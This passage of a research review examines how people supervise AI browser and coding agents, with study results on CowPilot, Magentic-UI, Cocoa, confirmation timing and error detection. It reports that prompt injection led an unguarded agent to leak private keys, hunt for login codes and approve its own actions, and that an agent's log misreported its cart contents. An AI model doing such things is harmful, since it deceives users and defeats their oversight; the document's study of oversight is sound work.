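| Both | GPT-4o | 95% | 6.36 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Agent alone | Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 7.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 4.77 | 4.15 | 1.15 |
| Person alone | none | 89% | 0 | 9.93 | none |

With GPT-4o, the person took 15.2% of the steps and the success rate nearly doubled. People mostly stepped in when the agent kept repeating an invalid action or did something plainly wrong, such as opening the "Customers" tab to look for an order. With the much smaller Llama model, the person took nearly half the steps, but the pair still succeeded less often than a person alone.

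On the fifth measure, the agent using GPT-4o took the last step in 52% of tasks, barely more than the 48% it completed alone. Huq and colleagues present this as the agent driving half of the successes. It also suggests that interventions seldom enabled the agent to finish by itself, and that the person usually completed the tasks the agent would have failed.

The figures also don't show that sharing saves time, because the study counted steps, not seconds. A user who shares the task performs about one action instead of ten but also watches about six proposals, which takes up to 32 seconds at five seconds each. Performing all ten actions alone might take less time. The shared mode's six-point lead over a person working alone amounts to fewer than two tasks out of 27. Someone who has just watched the agent fail a task also knows where to step in the next time, and Huq and colleagues acknowledge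 that the order of the runs may have biased the comparison between the agent alone and the shared mode.

Huq and colleagues also know their system's habits better than a newcomer would. Their case study shows that a practised, attentive user can rescue a mediocre agent with about one action per task, but not how often a newcomer would notice that the agent needed rescuing. They say that results may vary with the user, and they list the need for constant observation among the design's limitations. CowCorpus, the dataset of interventions behind *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, was collected with the same extension, again using GPT-4o.

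### Magentic-UI, where a second model decides when to ask

Magentic-UI is a team of agents under an LLM called the Orchestrator. One agent operates the browser, one writes code and one handles files. The software treats the user as a further member of the team, to whom the Orchestrator can assign work. As Mozannar and colleagues describe it, a task runs as follows:

1. The user types a request. If it is unclear, the Orchestrator asks a question. Otherwise it drafts a plan, in which each step has a title, some details and the name of the agent responsible.
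2. The user edits the plan, asks for another or accepts it. Execution starts only after the user accepts.
3. The Orchestrator assesses progress. It decides whether the plan still works, whether the current step is complete, what should happen next and who should do it.
4. If the plan no longer works, the Orchestrator writes a new one and returns to point 2. If the step is complete, it moves to the next step, or writes the final answer if none remains.
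5. It sends the next instruction to the chosen agent or to the user, then returns to point 3.

The user can interrupt this loop at any time by clicking in the browser. The Orchestrator can also ask the user for help, such as solving a CAPTCHA, but it is instructed to try the other agents first. Mozannar and colleagues chose the wording of this instruction by experimenting informally with the system, because they had no data on when to interrupt the user that they could use to tune it.

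A separate mechanism, the action guard, decides which actions need approval. The developer labels every type of action as never, always or possibly irreversible. Actions that are never irreversible, such as scrolling, run at once. The user has to approve those that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file. If an action is possibly irreversible, such as clicking a button, the software sends the proposed action and the task history to another LLM, which decides whether approval is needed and answers only "yes" or "no". Its instructions list four grounds for requiring approval: consequences for the user's safety or security, changes that are hard to undo, effects on data or privacy, and effects on other people. Submitting a form, buying something and typing sensitive information require approval, but entering an ordinary search query does not. If in doubt, the model should require approval.

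In the hotel booking, this guard would probably stop at the same two steps as the risk-gated design in the first section and allow the click on July 9. Its instructions cover whether an action could do harm but not whether it matches the plan.

The plan doesn't fill this gap, because its steps are large. On three of the four benchmarks Mozannar and colleagues used, the median plan had two steps, so one approved step could cover a long series of clicks. They also found that agents often did more within a step than its description included.

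When the task ends, the user gets a final answer and any files. They can check the answer by reviewing the recorded actions and screenshots or by asking follow-up questions. A question that requires more browsing starts a new round of planning.

### Simulated users and real ones

Mozannar and colleagues first measured how much a user's help adds by having an LLM play the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of factual questions that take browsing, files and code to answer. The simulated user commented on Magentic-UI's plan, replied when Magentic-UI asked for help, and gave a final answer if Magentic-UI produced none.

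| Setting | Correct answers | Tasks in which Magentic-UI asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| No user | 30.3% | none |
| Simulated user with a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| Simulated user who knew a human-written solution plan | 51.9% | 10% |

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that light human feedback can improve performance with a fraction of the effort of doing the work by hand. But requests for help can explain at most 10 of the 21.6 points gained, even if every request in the last row turned a failure into a success. The rest must have come from comments on the plan and from answers that the simulated user supplied itself, in 18% of tasks. The simulated user also gave away the solution in 6% of the tasks that Magentic-UI did answer.

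They call these results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real people can step in whenever they like. That holds only for people who notice when to step in. Real users may miss the moment because, unlike a simulated user, they may be busy with something else and not read everything the agent sends.

The real users were twelve employees of a large technology company, all familiar with agents but new to Magentic-UI. In an hour-long session, each ran three tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, listing a recipe site's tuna appetizers, and working out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They gave the system 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, but only five said they'd like to use it frequently, and the most common complaint was that it was slow.

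Participants disagreed about the approvals. Six saw no need for one before adding an item to the shopping cart, though a guard that asks when in doubt can be expected to ask such questions. Four wanted approvals before payments. Two thought the system asked about the right number of questions, and two would have accepted more than strictly necessary. Three found it excessive to have to approve a new plan after requesting the change themselves. Four wanted a third option, besides accepting and rejecting, that let them tell the agent what to do instead.

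This first report didn't include how often participants ended up with correct results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a later paper largely from the same team, gives those figures for what appear to be the same sessions. Of the attempts that ran to completion, the final result was wrong in one of nine on the pizza task, five of ten on the appetizers and ten of twelve on the aquarium, or about half in total. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held two. The participant read the log and believed it. In six runs of the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer.

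An action guard is not designed to stop for an estimated price, because estimating is neither irreversible nor dangerous. So a system can ask before every risky action and seem pleasant to its users, yet still leave them with a wrong answer half the time. Twelve people and three tasks are too few for a reliable error rate, and the researchers had picked tasks that were likely to need checking. Mozannar and colleagues also say that they did not measure productivity, which would take long controlled trials with and without the system.

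The security tests mentioned in the first section give a stronger reason for having safeguards. None of the 24 attack scenarios succeeded with the default settings, but Mozannar and colleagues also tested a development version with the safeguards switched off in the code. GPT-4o still recognised fake login pages and similar tricks, but prompt injection got the agent to leak private keys, to search email for one-time login codes, and to log into Magentic-UI's own interface and approve its own actions. Confirmation prompts don't protect users if the agent can click "Accept" itself, so the isolated browser in the normal version matters as much as the prompts.

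### Cocoa, where the user divides up the plan

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) lets people decide in advance which parts of a job to do themselves. A researcher highlights a question in a project document, and the agent offers several plans for answering it. The chosen plan appears in the document as an editable list, with a switch beside each step that assigns it to the agent or the researcher. A typical plan might have the agent search for papers, the researcher pick the important ones and the agent summarise them.

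In Cocoa, the user can run the plan continuously, and the agent works until it reaches a step assigned to the user. They can also run it one step at a time, reading each result and removing or adding papers before starting the next step. If an edit makes the rest of the plan incoherent, Cocoa replaces the later steps with new ones. The user can also go back to an earlier step, change it and run it again, a feature that several participants in the Magentic-UI study had asked for.

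In a laboratory study, 16 researchers worked on questions from their own projects, once with Cocoa and once with a chat window connected to the same GPT-4o agent. They found Cocoa easier to steer, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 versus 3 for the chat. Ratings for ease of use and general usefulness did not differ significantly. Participants spent 34% of the session inspecting output in Cocoa and 54% in the chat, and used some of the time this freed to correct the agent's results directly.

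Some participants ran the plan one step at a time so that a bad list of papers wouldn't spoil later steps. Others let everything run and planned to fix the result afterwards. Most gave nearly every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity about what it could do. Seven of them then used Cocoa in their own work for a week and kept more steps for themselves, especially close reading, writing and decisions about the direction of the research. One often kept the last step because they didn't trust the agent with the project's main innovation, which nobody had done before. People's choices in a first session are evidently a poor guide to how they'll divide the work later, which is also a problem for the hour-long study of Magentic-UI.

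### The rubber-stamping argument

Many agents have no plan to show because they use ReAct, a common method in which the model reasons about the situation, takes one action, looks at the result and reasons again. Feng and colleagues grant that such an agent could keep its user informed by asking for approval of every step, but they object that this takes away the agent's autonomy even where the user would gladly grant it. They also argue that if approval is the only form of supervision, it turns into "repetitive rubber-stamping" and the user may stop paying attention. They prefer that the agent present its plan at the start, so that users can spot the risky steps, such as those involving passwords, and keep those for themselves.

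The argument is plausible, but Feng and colleagues didn't test it. None of their participants had to approve every step, and they compared their prototype with a chat window. The only work they cite for the argument is *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), which they also cite for the cost of running agents and for the view that evaluations should control for that cost.

CowPilot is a useful test case because its agent proposes one action at a time and shows no plan. The argument doesn't apply to it in two respects. Approval isn't the user's only form of supervision, because they can take over and do the step themselves. They also can't rubber-stamp actions, because CowPilot doesn't require approval. But they can stop watching, which is arguably worse, because CowPilot continues when its user leaves, while a strict step-by-step agent would stop.

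Feng and colleagues' second criticism fits CowPilot better. In their introduction, they group CowPilot with Magentic-UI and other systems that let the user interrupt the agent, and they object that interrupting is reactive and depends on the user constantly knowing where the agent has gone wrong. Huq and colleagues concede much of this in their own remark about constant observation.

The three authors who used CowPilot hadn't stopped paying attention, since they stepped in about once every ten steps. But an agent that fails half its tasks gives people a reason to stay alert. At the reliability of 0.989 per step estimated in the previous section, an agent proposes a wrong action about once in 90 steps, or once in a dozen tasks of the length that CowPilot's users did. Someone who has just seen 89 sensible proposals is poorly prepared to catch a mistake in the next one. If the argument about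 attention is right, it should apply more strongly to today's agents than to the one in CowPilot.

It is less certain that a plan at the start solves the problem. People can rubber-stamp a plan too. Cocoa's users left about two thirds of the proposed steps unedited, and the figures don't distinguish steps they judged to be good from steps they hardly read. A plan also can't show errors of execution, such as the click on July 9. Cocoa's steps are also unusually well suited to this approach because each produces something worth reading, such as a list of papers, whereas "Choose the check-in date" produces only a highlighted square in a calendar.

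Cocoa's step-by-step mode suggests a compromise. It stops after each step, much as a strict web agent would, but some participants chose it because they could judge each result and change it immediately. A web agent could similarly stop after it gets search results or fills in a form, and let the user correct the page directly before it continues. This idea extrapolates from literature searches to web forms, and none of the three studies tested it.

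### What a better model changes

The figures for all three systems come largely from tests with GPT-4o, and newer agents perform far better. *cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026) reports a browser agent that completes 80.4% of 179 WebArena tasks on its own. People completed 78.2% of the same tasks. CowPilot's users did a different set of 27 tasks, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but on this benchmark people no longer have the large advantage over the agent that CowPilot was designed around.

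Watching an agent's steps gains less when the agent succeeds more often on its own. CowPilot's users raised the success rate by 47 percentage points while watching 6.36 agent steps per task, or about 14 steps for each additional success. An agent that already succeeds 80% of the time leaves at most 20 points to gain. If the tasks were equally long, even a user who corrected every failure would have to watch about 32 steps for each additional success.

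Magentic-UI's results with simulated users were already out of date when they were published. Magentic-UI scored 51.9% with help from a well-informed simulated user. By July 2025, the best autonomous system had scored 80% on GAIA's test questions, according to Mozannar and colleagues' own comparison. The two scores come from different sets of questions, but the gap is large.

The best agents on *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a newer benchmark with harder tasks, ran on GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each completed 62.3% of the tasks within 50 steps, which still leaves room for a person to help. Nobody has published a run of CowPilot's shared mode on tasks like these, so how much a person would add is unknown.

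Other findings depend less on the model. Seven of Magentic-UI's twelve participants edited the plan to add their own preferences, and several changed their minds about what to order after seeing the menu. The scientists who tried out early ideas for Cocoa wanted to do some of the reading themselves because reading gave them ideas. A more accurate agent would make fewer mistakes for these people to catch, but it still couldn't act on preferences they hadn't yet formed.

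## Experiments on how much time confirmation costs or saves

The studies of CowPilot and Magentic-UI left open whether supervising an agent saves time. Zhou and colleagues measured task times when they tested their scheduling model on 48 people. Each participant supervised simulated agents, in some runs with a few checkpoints chosen by the model and in others with a single check at the end. The checkpoints reduced the average task time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds.

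### A few checkpoints against one check at the end

The participants came from a university community, and 85% of them used LLMs at least weekly. Each completed seven runs. Six of these formed three pairs, one each for online shopping, image editing and the cooking game Overcooked. In each pair, one run had checkpoints and the other had only the final check. Both runs had an error at the same point in the task, but their content differed. For example, one might be an order of office supplies and the other an order of fitness equipment. The seventh run had no error, so that participants wouldn't expect one every time.

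Zhou and colleagues simulated the agents because real ones vary so much in speed and accuracy that the effect of the checks would be hard to see. They based the errors on real failures. The shopping agent didn't replace an out-of-stock item, the image editor outlined the wrong area, and the game agent went to the wrong ingredient dispenser. At each check, participants could click on any past action to see the screen as it was then. They marked the first wrong step, and the agent redid everything from there.

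The table shows how much time the checkpoints saved in each task. Every run in a pair contained a planted error, so the reliability figures affected only where the checkpoints went.

| Task | Steps | Assumed reliability per step | Agent's time per step | Time saved by checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 20 s | 47.6 s (17.4%) |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 10 s | 17.4 s (7.5%) |
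| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 10 s | 49.0 s (15.6%) |

The evidence for a time saving is strongest for shopping. The results for image editing (p = 0.024) and the game (p = 0.044) are statistically significant but weaker.

The position of the error mattered more than the type of task. Checkpoints shortened the run by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5% when the error came late. Without checkpoints, an agent that makes an early error and runs to the end has to repeat almost the whole task. After a late error it has to repeat only a few steps, so checkpoints save little time, and the user has already spent time on checks that found nothing.

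Most of the time saved was the agent's, not the user's. Averaged over both kinds of run, confirming took 32 seconds, diagnosing 22 seconds and the agent's work 196 seconds. Checkpoints cut diagnosis by 17%, or about 4 seconds, so nearly all of the 36 seconds saved must have come from work the agent didn't have to repeat. Participants also spent more time confirming, so the total time they spent confirming and diagnosing may not have fallen at all. A user who does something else while the agent works would gain little. The measured times may also include waiting that participants didn't do, since seven average-length runs would take 29 minutes and the sessions lasted about 15.

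The comparison also covers only runs that went wrong. In a run without errors, checkpoints can only add time. When the error came late, they added about 12 seconds more than they saved. If they add roughly the same amount to an error-free run, they save as much time as they add overall when one run in four contains an error. The agents discussed in the section on models were close to that rate, failing 20% of desktop tasks and 28% of tasks on normal copies of websites. On the altered websites, where the best agent failed more than half the tasks, the same checkpoints would save about 15 seconds per task. The scheduling model would place fewer checks for a more reliable agent, which would reduce the time lost.

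Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) still preferred the checkpoints, while 7 preferred a single check at the end. Most (77%) disagreed that the checkpoints had disrupted the task. One participant said that after a final check they didn't know which step to look at. Another wanted frequent checks for planning a trip but only a final one for groceries. Such intuitions about which tasks need frequent checks can be wrong. Many participants considered shopping trivial, but agents often failed at it, and it was the task where checkpoints saved the largest share of time.

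### What it takes to confirm every action

No group in this experiment confirmed every step. Zhou and colleagues compared their checkpoints only with the final check, which they regarded as normal practice, because testing more strategies would have multiplied the number of conditions. Their case against confirming every step rests on the simulations behind the U-shaped curve and on interviews with eight people. One of the 48 participants praised the checkpoints for avoiding "the constant interruptions of confirming every small step", but had not experienced those interruptions in the study.

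The experiment also suggests that the simulations overstate how much time confirmation takes. The simulations used a fixed confirmation time for each type of task, but participants took 38% less time per confirmation when they had checkpoints, because each check covered only the most recent steps. Confirming twelve steps at 10 seconds each takes two minutes. If each confirmation takes 38% less time, the total is 74 seconds, which is still about twice the time the checkpoints saved.

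Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured the time directly. In the study, 113 people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, which included answering email and organizing a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were part of the day's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a pass for the airport lounge. Three groups supervised the same day under different rules.

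| When the assistant asked | People | Questions per person | Time spent, including any setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 34 | 18.0 | 142.1 s |
| Before actions that a language model had flagged | 44 | 10.0 | 120.0 s |
| According to four rules set by the user | 35 | 10.9 | 128.8 s |

Approving everything took 7.9 seconds per action, close to the ten seconds assumed in the earlier calculations. The second group answered 44% fewer questions but spent only 16% less time, or under three seconds less for each question avoided. The language model had let eight actions through, all of them part of the assigned tasks. People probably approve such actions quickly, so asking only about doubtful actions removes the questions that take the least time. User-set rules saved an adjusted 12.9 seconds, but this could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 46.3 seconds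 saved to 20.6 seconds lost. Yan expects the rules to save more over longer use, because people set them only once.

These times measure how long approval takes but not its benefits, since no group worked without questions and nobody had to repair a failed task. The actions were also larger than most steps a web agent takes. A plain sentence described each one, so participants didn't have to inspect a web page. A web agent's step, such as "click July 4th", may take less reading to approve, but the user also has to look at the calendar.

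How an agent presents its work also affects how long people take to check it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed.

### Whether approving each step improves the result

An eight-second check saves time only if it prevents a longer repair. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how much checks improve the outcome of six everyday tasks. The study recruited 347 people online and analysed the results of 248. Most of the others were excluded because they failed an attention check. Participants worked with an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model at the time. The agent wrote a plan, then turned each main step into one action in a simulated service, such as creating an alarm.

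The participants formed four groups. One could not influence the agent, one could edit its plan, one had to approve its actions one at a time, and one did both. Those who approved actions could let each one proceed, describe a change in words, or choose a different action themselves. This is step-level confirmation. He and colleagues could compare it with a group that had no checks, which Zhou and colleagues did not have. The table shows how often the agent achieved the correct result.

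| Task | Perceived risk | First plan | No involvement | Approving steps | Editing the plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | High | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | High | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Booking a television repair | High | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Setting alarms | Low | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Return flight | Low | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
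| Trip to Japan | Low | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| All six | | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Approving each step made almost no difference on average. It clearly helped only with the trip to Japan, where the plan was right but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Users who saw that choice could correct it, though more than three quarters of the trips still went wrong. Step-level confirmation couldn't help with the currency exchanges, because the plan had combined two transactions in one step. The agent carried out only one of them, and users couldn't add a step once execution had begun. Users who could edit the plan could have separated the transactions, but few of them got the task right.

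Editing also damaged good plans. In the alarm task, the agent succeeded 95% of the time when unsupervised, but only 75% of the time after users had edited the plan. Even with a perfect plan at the start, 235 of 717 runs ended with a wrong result. Almost half of these failures came from a wrong detail in an action, the same kind of error as the click on July 9.

Involving people didn't make them better at judging the agent. He and colleagues counted trust as well calibrated when a participant trusted something correct or distrusted something wrong. In the tasks with flawed plans, most participants trusted the plan, so only 3% to 27% of each group judged it correctly. One wrote that they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The three tasks with flawed plans were also the ones people considered risky, so the experiment can't show whether people check more carefully when money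 is at stake.

Editing plans increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and approving steps increased effort. People were also less confident about whichever stage they had taken part in. He and colleagues give no times per task, but they paid the group that both edited plans and approved steps for ten minutes more than the expected 30, or about 100 seconds more for each of the six tasks. The overall gain was two percentage points, which could be due to chance. Current agents make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5-turbo, so users would have fewer to correct, but the approvals would take just as long.

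### Guiding the user through the work

Explaining each step and leaving the user to perform it takes more of the user's time than asking for approval. Khurana, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me*, compared this kind of guidance with full automation. They built two assistants for the spreadsheet program Google Sheets and the design program Figma. AutoCopilot tried to complete a whole task from a typed request. GuidedCopilot gave illustrated instructions and could perform routine steps, such as sorting a column, when the user pressed a button beside them. Before pressing it, the user could correct the values the assistant had taken from the request.

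Twenty people used both AutoCopilot and GuidedCopilot in Sheets and Figma. One task was to find the five top products in a spreadsheet and chart their sales by region, and another was to design a web page with a login section and a product display. Nobody finished a task with AutoCopilot. With GuidedCopilot, 11 people finished in Sheets and 6 in Figma, which none of them had used before. On average, participants completed 88.5% of the steps in Sheets with GuidedCopilot and 35% with AutoCopilot. In Figma, they completed 55% with GuidedCopilot and 20% with AutoCopilot.

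AutoCopilot was a weak example of automation. It chose from a set of prepared functions and could fail when a request needed several at once. In one task it colored a whole sheet instead of only the values above 40 in one column. A current agent would probably do far better, so the completion rates are little help in deciding whether people should let a good agent work alone.

The study is more useful for showing how failed automation slows users down. Khurana and colleagues didn't report how long the tasks took, but they counted 192 repeated attempts and corrections with AutoCopilot and 89 with the guide. About three quarters of those with AutoCopilot involved undoing something it had done, whereas more than half of those with the guide were improvements, such as resizing a shape. Six participants gave up on AutoCopilot altogether.

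With the guide, 18 of 20 participants felt more productive in Sheets and 14 of 20 in Figma. Six preferred the fully automated AutoCopilot. They were mainly male computer science professionals who thought it saved them time. One didn't care how to draw shapes in Figma and wanted a template to improve. These participants found a Figma template easier to repair than spreadsheet formulas. Full automation therefore seems to suit visual tasks where a rough result is useful and its faults are easy to see. In Sheets, 13 people felt less in control with AutoCopilot because they couldn't tell whether its results were right.

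The guide gave most people a greater sense of control in both programs, and 16 of 20 thought it helped them learn the steps. Half applied what they had learned in Figma to their next task. In a comparison of completion times, the time spent this way would count as delay, although a user who does the same task every month may recover it. The sessions lasted only an hour, so the study can't show whether anyone did.

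### Why the waiting time is hard to use

With step-level confirmation, the user also waits while the agent works between questions. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined why people find it hard to use short waits to do other things. The researchers first interviewed 12 people who use agents daily for programming, research and other work. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, though they mostly found its log hard to follow. Eleven switched to other work, and seven turned to their phones or social media.

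The interviewees couldn't choose a suitable activity for the wait because they couldn't predict how long it would last. One said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". It might also stall or need an answer. Someone who switches to another task therefore has to keep checking on the agent. Pu and colleagues distinguish this from an ordinary interruption, where the main difficulty is getting back into the first task.

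They then observed 16 people who used agents to build small web applications or generate videos. The median wait was 76 seconds. Participants left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits, and 10 of the 16 weren't quite happy with how they had spent the time. Each participant also did a task with Sidecar, a side chat that could read the agent's work, point out decisions the agent had made and suggest ideas. The waits were about as long, but participants left the tab in only 7 of 63. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for progress made while waiting rose from 2 to 5. Mental demand also rose, from 2.5 to 5.

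These agents didn't ask for approval before each step, but their wait times help estimate how often agents that do would interrupt the user. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a step took the agent 10 or 20 seconds, so an agent that confirmed every step would call the user back that often. A checkpoint every four steps would leave gaps of 40 to 80 seconds, about the length that participants in the other study found hard to use. Checking only at the end is hardly better in a task of two or three minutes, but it would leave the user free for all of a 40-minute task. The seven or eight checkpoints that the square-root formula gives for a 100-step task would divide those 40 minutes into pieces of about five minutes.

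### When a check is a net delay

On this evidence, a check usually takes more time than it saves if errors are rare or come late. It also wastes time if the user can't see the error or can't repair it at that point, as with the missing currency exchange. A check after the first few steps is more useful than one near the end, unless the last step is irreversible. None of these experiments included real losses, so they can't measure how useful a check before a payment is.

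Short tasks that the agent nearly always gets right, such as setting an alarm, are poor candidates for step-level confirmation. He et al. point out that people won't use an assistant if controlling it takes more effort than doing the task themselves. Long tasks are harder to judge. A user who would stay at the screen anyway benefits if confirmation means the agent repeats less work, but a user who would otherwise leave loses that free time.

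No published experiment appears to have measured whether confirming each step slows experienced users down more than it slows beginners. Zhou and colleagues included 13 advanced users of agents but don't report their times separately. The preference for AutoCopilot among computer science professionals suggests that skilled users find step-by-step help slow. In a follow-up test by Khurana and colleagues, all four experienced Photoshop users liked a version that skipped steps they had already done. But one computer science professional gave up on AutoCopilot after repeated corrections and finished the task with the guide.

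Experts may also choose to check more. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 professionals and found that experts more often divided up the work, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often delegated the work and reviewed the output superficially. People tended to complete less of the task when they worked in ways that preserved their understanding.

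Experience with AI assistants is different from knowledge of the task. In He and colleagues' study, participants with more experience of such assistants trusted the agent more, but they got no better results and were slightly worse at judging whether it had succeeded (a correlation of −0.195). A user may approve a step on a booking site quickly because they know the site well and can see that the step is right, or because they are used to agents and don't look.

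## Experiments on whether people catch the agent's mistakes

Confirming an action protects users only if they notice what is wrong with it. Chen and colleagues compared four oversight strategies by having 48 people supervise computer-use agents on live websites. One strategy asked the user to confirm every action, while others relied on a plan. The strategy more reliably affected how often people encountered a problematic action than whether they corrected it once it was visible.

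### Fewer mistakes to catch, or more mistakes caught

Chen and colleagues describe each strategy by what the user hands over at one time, such as a single click or a plan for a whole booking, and by how much the user takes part while the agent works. With step-level confirmation, the user hands over one action at a time and stays involved throughout.

An experiment can count how many mistakes get past users or measure what share of mistakes users catch, and the two can give different results. Chen and colleagues found that agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but users' success in stopping such actions didn't improve to the same degree. In an invented example with a similar pattern, an agent makes 100 hotel bookings under each of two designs. Under the first, it does something problematic in 40 bookings, such as choosing a room that the user can't cancel,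 and users stop it in 20. Under the second, it does so in 20 and users stop it in 10. The second design lets half as many mistakes through, but users catch half of the mistakes under both.

Step-level confirmation lets users reject each action before the agent takes it, but having that chance isn't enough to stop mistakes. Chen and colleagues' qualitative findings suggest that, whatever controls people had, they intervened when they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgment.

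The share of mistakes that users stop is hard to compare between strategies. If a good plan removes the obvious mistakes, those that remain may be harder to spot, and the people who approved the plan will look like worse supervisors than they are. The result also seems to conflict with He and colleagues' experiment, in which editing the plan lowered the success rate from 54% to 47%, but the two studies measured different things. A plan can keep an agent away from unwanted actions and still contain a wrong detail that spoils the outcome. Chen and colleagues found that no strategy was best overall in users' own ratings, and the clearest differences between situations were in trust.

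Dark patterns are page designs that push visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for travel insurance. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that in 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for one when they supervised an agent. But they avoided some manipulations without ever identifying them, so the lower rate doesn't show that supervising made them more watchful.

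The split screen made the agent hard to watch because people had to divide their attention between its written plan and its actions on the live page. OpenAI's browsing agent Operator asked for confirmation before sensitive actions, such as placing an order. Participants were still frustrated when it chose among several valid options without consulting them, and a manipulative default or a hidden term is more likely to go unnoticed when it does this.

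### Reading the agent's log

A user who approves steps one by one reads a short description of each, and these descriptions form a log. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues examined how well people find errors in such logs. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

In the first study, about half of the finished Magentic-UI results were wrong. Inattention explains only some of this, because several participants voiced a doubt but didn't pursue it. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants found this out, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right time. One participant noticed that the agent had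 found only five of six tuna recipes but thought that was probably good enough.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary that the researchers had made by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A short text explained the answer and linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions. Each participant saw three answers with each kind of summary, and two of the three answers were wrong.

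| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

People were worst at catching wrong answers with the flowchart, which emphasized the agent's process most. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the process looked reasonable, and one said they could have followed a similar process themselves. Step-level confirmation probably has the same weakness. A user asked to confirm a step such as "filter the results by price" is likely to judge whether the step is sensible, and it nearly always is. The comparison between the summaries is rough, however, because each had its own tasks, some of which may have been harder than others.

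In the third study, the researchers put a specification next to the full log and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original log. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and average ratings published by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

| | Original log | New display |
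|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The two extra correct judgments came from right answers that people no longer rejected. With the new display, people caught the same number of wrong answers as before. They caught them faster, but they were also more confident about the ones they missed. The study was so small that the confidence intervals for all these effects include zero, except the one for the increase in confidence about missed errors, which barely excludes it.

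The display may have caused the false confidence. Its annotations came from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green check mark. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

These people had better conditions for catching errors than most users. They knew their job was to judge the answer, they could search the web, and they took almost four minutes per answer. They still missed 11 of 24 errors. Someone approving a single step has less to look at but also spends far less time, and Yan's participants took 7.9 seconds per action.

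Some errors are missing steps, which the user is never asked to confirm. In most of the failed searches for tuna appetizers, the agent didn't scroll down to the recipes in the appetizer section. Confirming every action can't catch this error unless the user notices that the scroll is missing. Participants in the second study wanted to see what the agent had looked for without success and which other options it could have chosen, but a list of proposed actions doesn't include either.

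### Flawed work that passes its tests

In programming tasks, researchers can plant an error and know exactly which check would reveal it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 36 programmers.

Each participant used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a silent defect, meaning that the code violated one requirement but passed the supplied tests. In the remaining two, a defect made the tests fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent. The instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functions.

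Participants readily identified the visible failures but resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most had made some effort to check. The table shows how far they got.

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
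| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Resolved it | 26 |

Participants resolved two more defects without a targeted check, which brings the total to 28. In 23 cases the extra check was generic: people ran the supplied example again, or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In the billing task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and the planted defect made the code ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but testing a cancelled charge wouldn't. In five cases, participants produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't realize what it meant. Someone supervising the hotel booking likewise has to know to check the calendar as well as the proposal.

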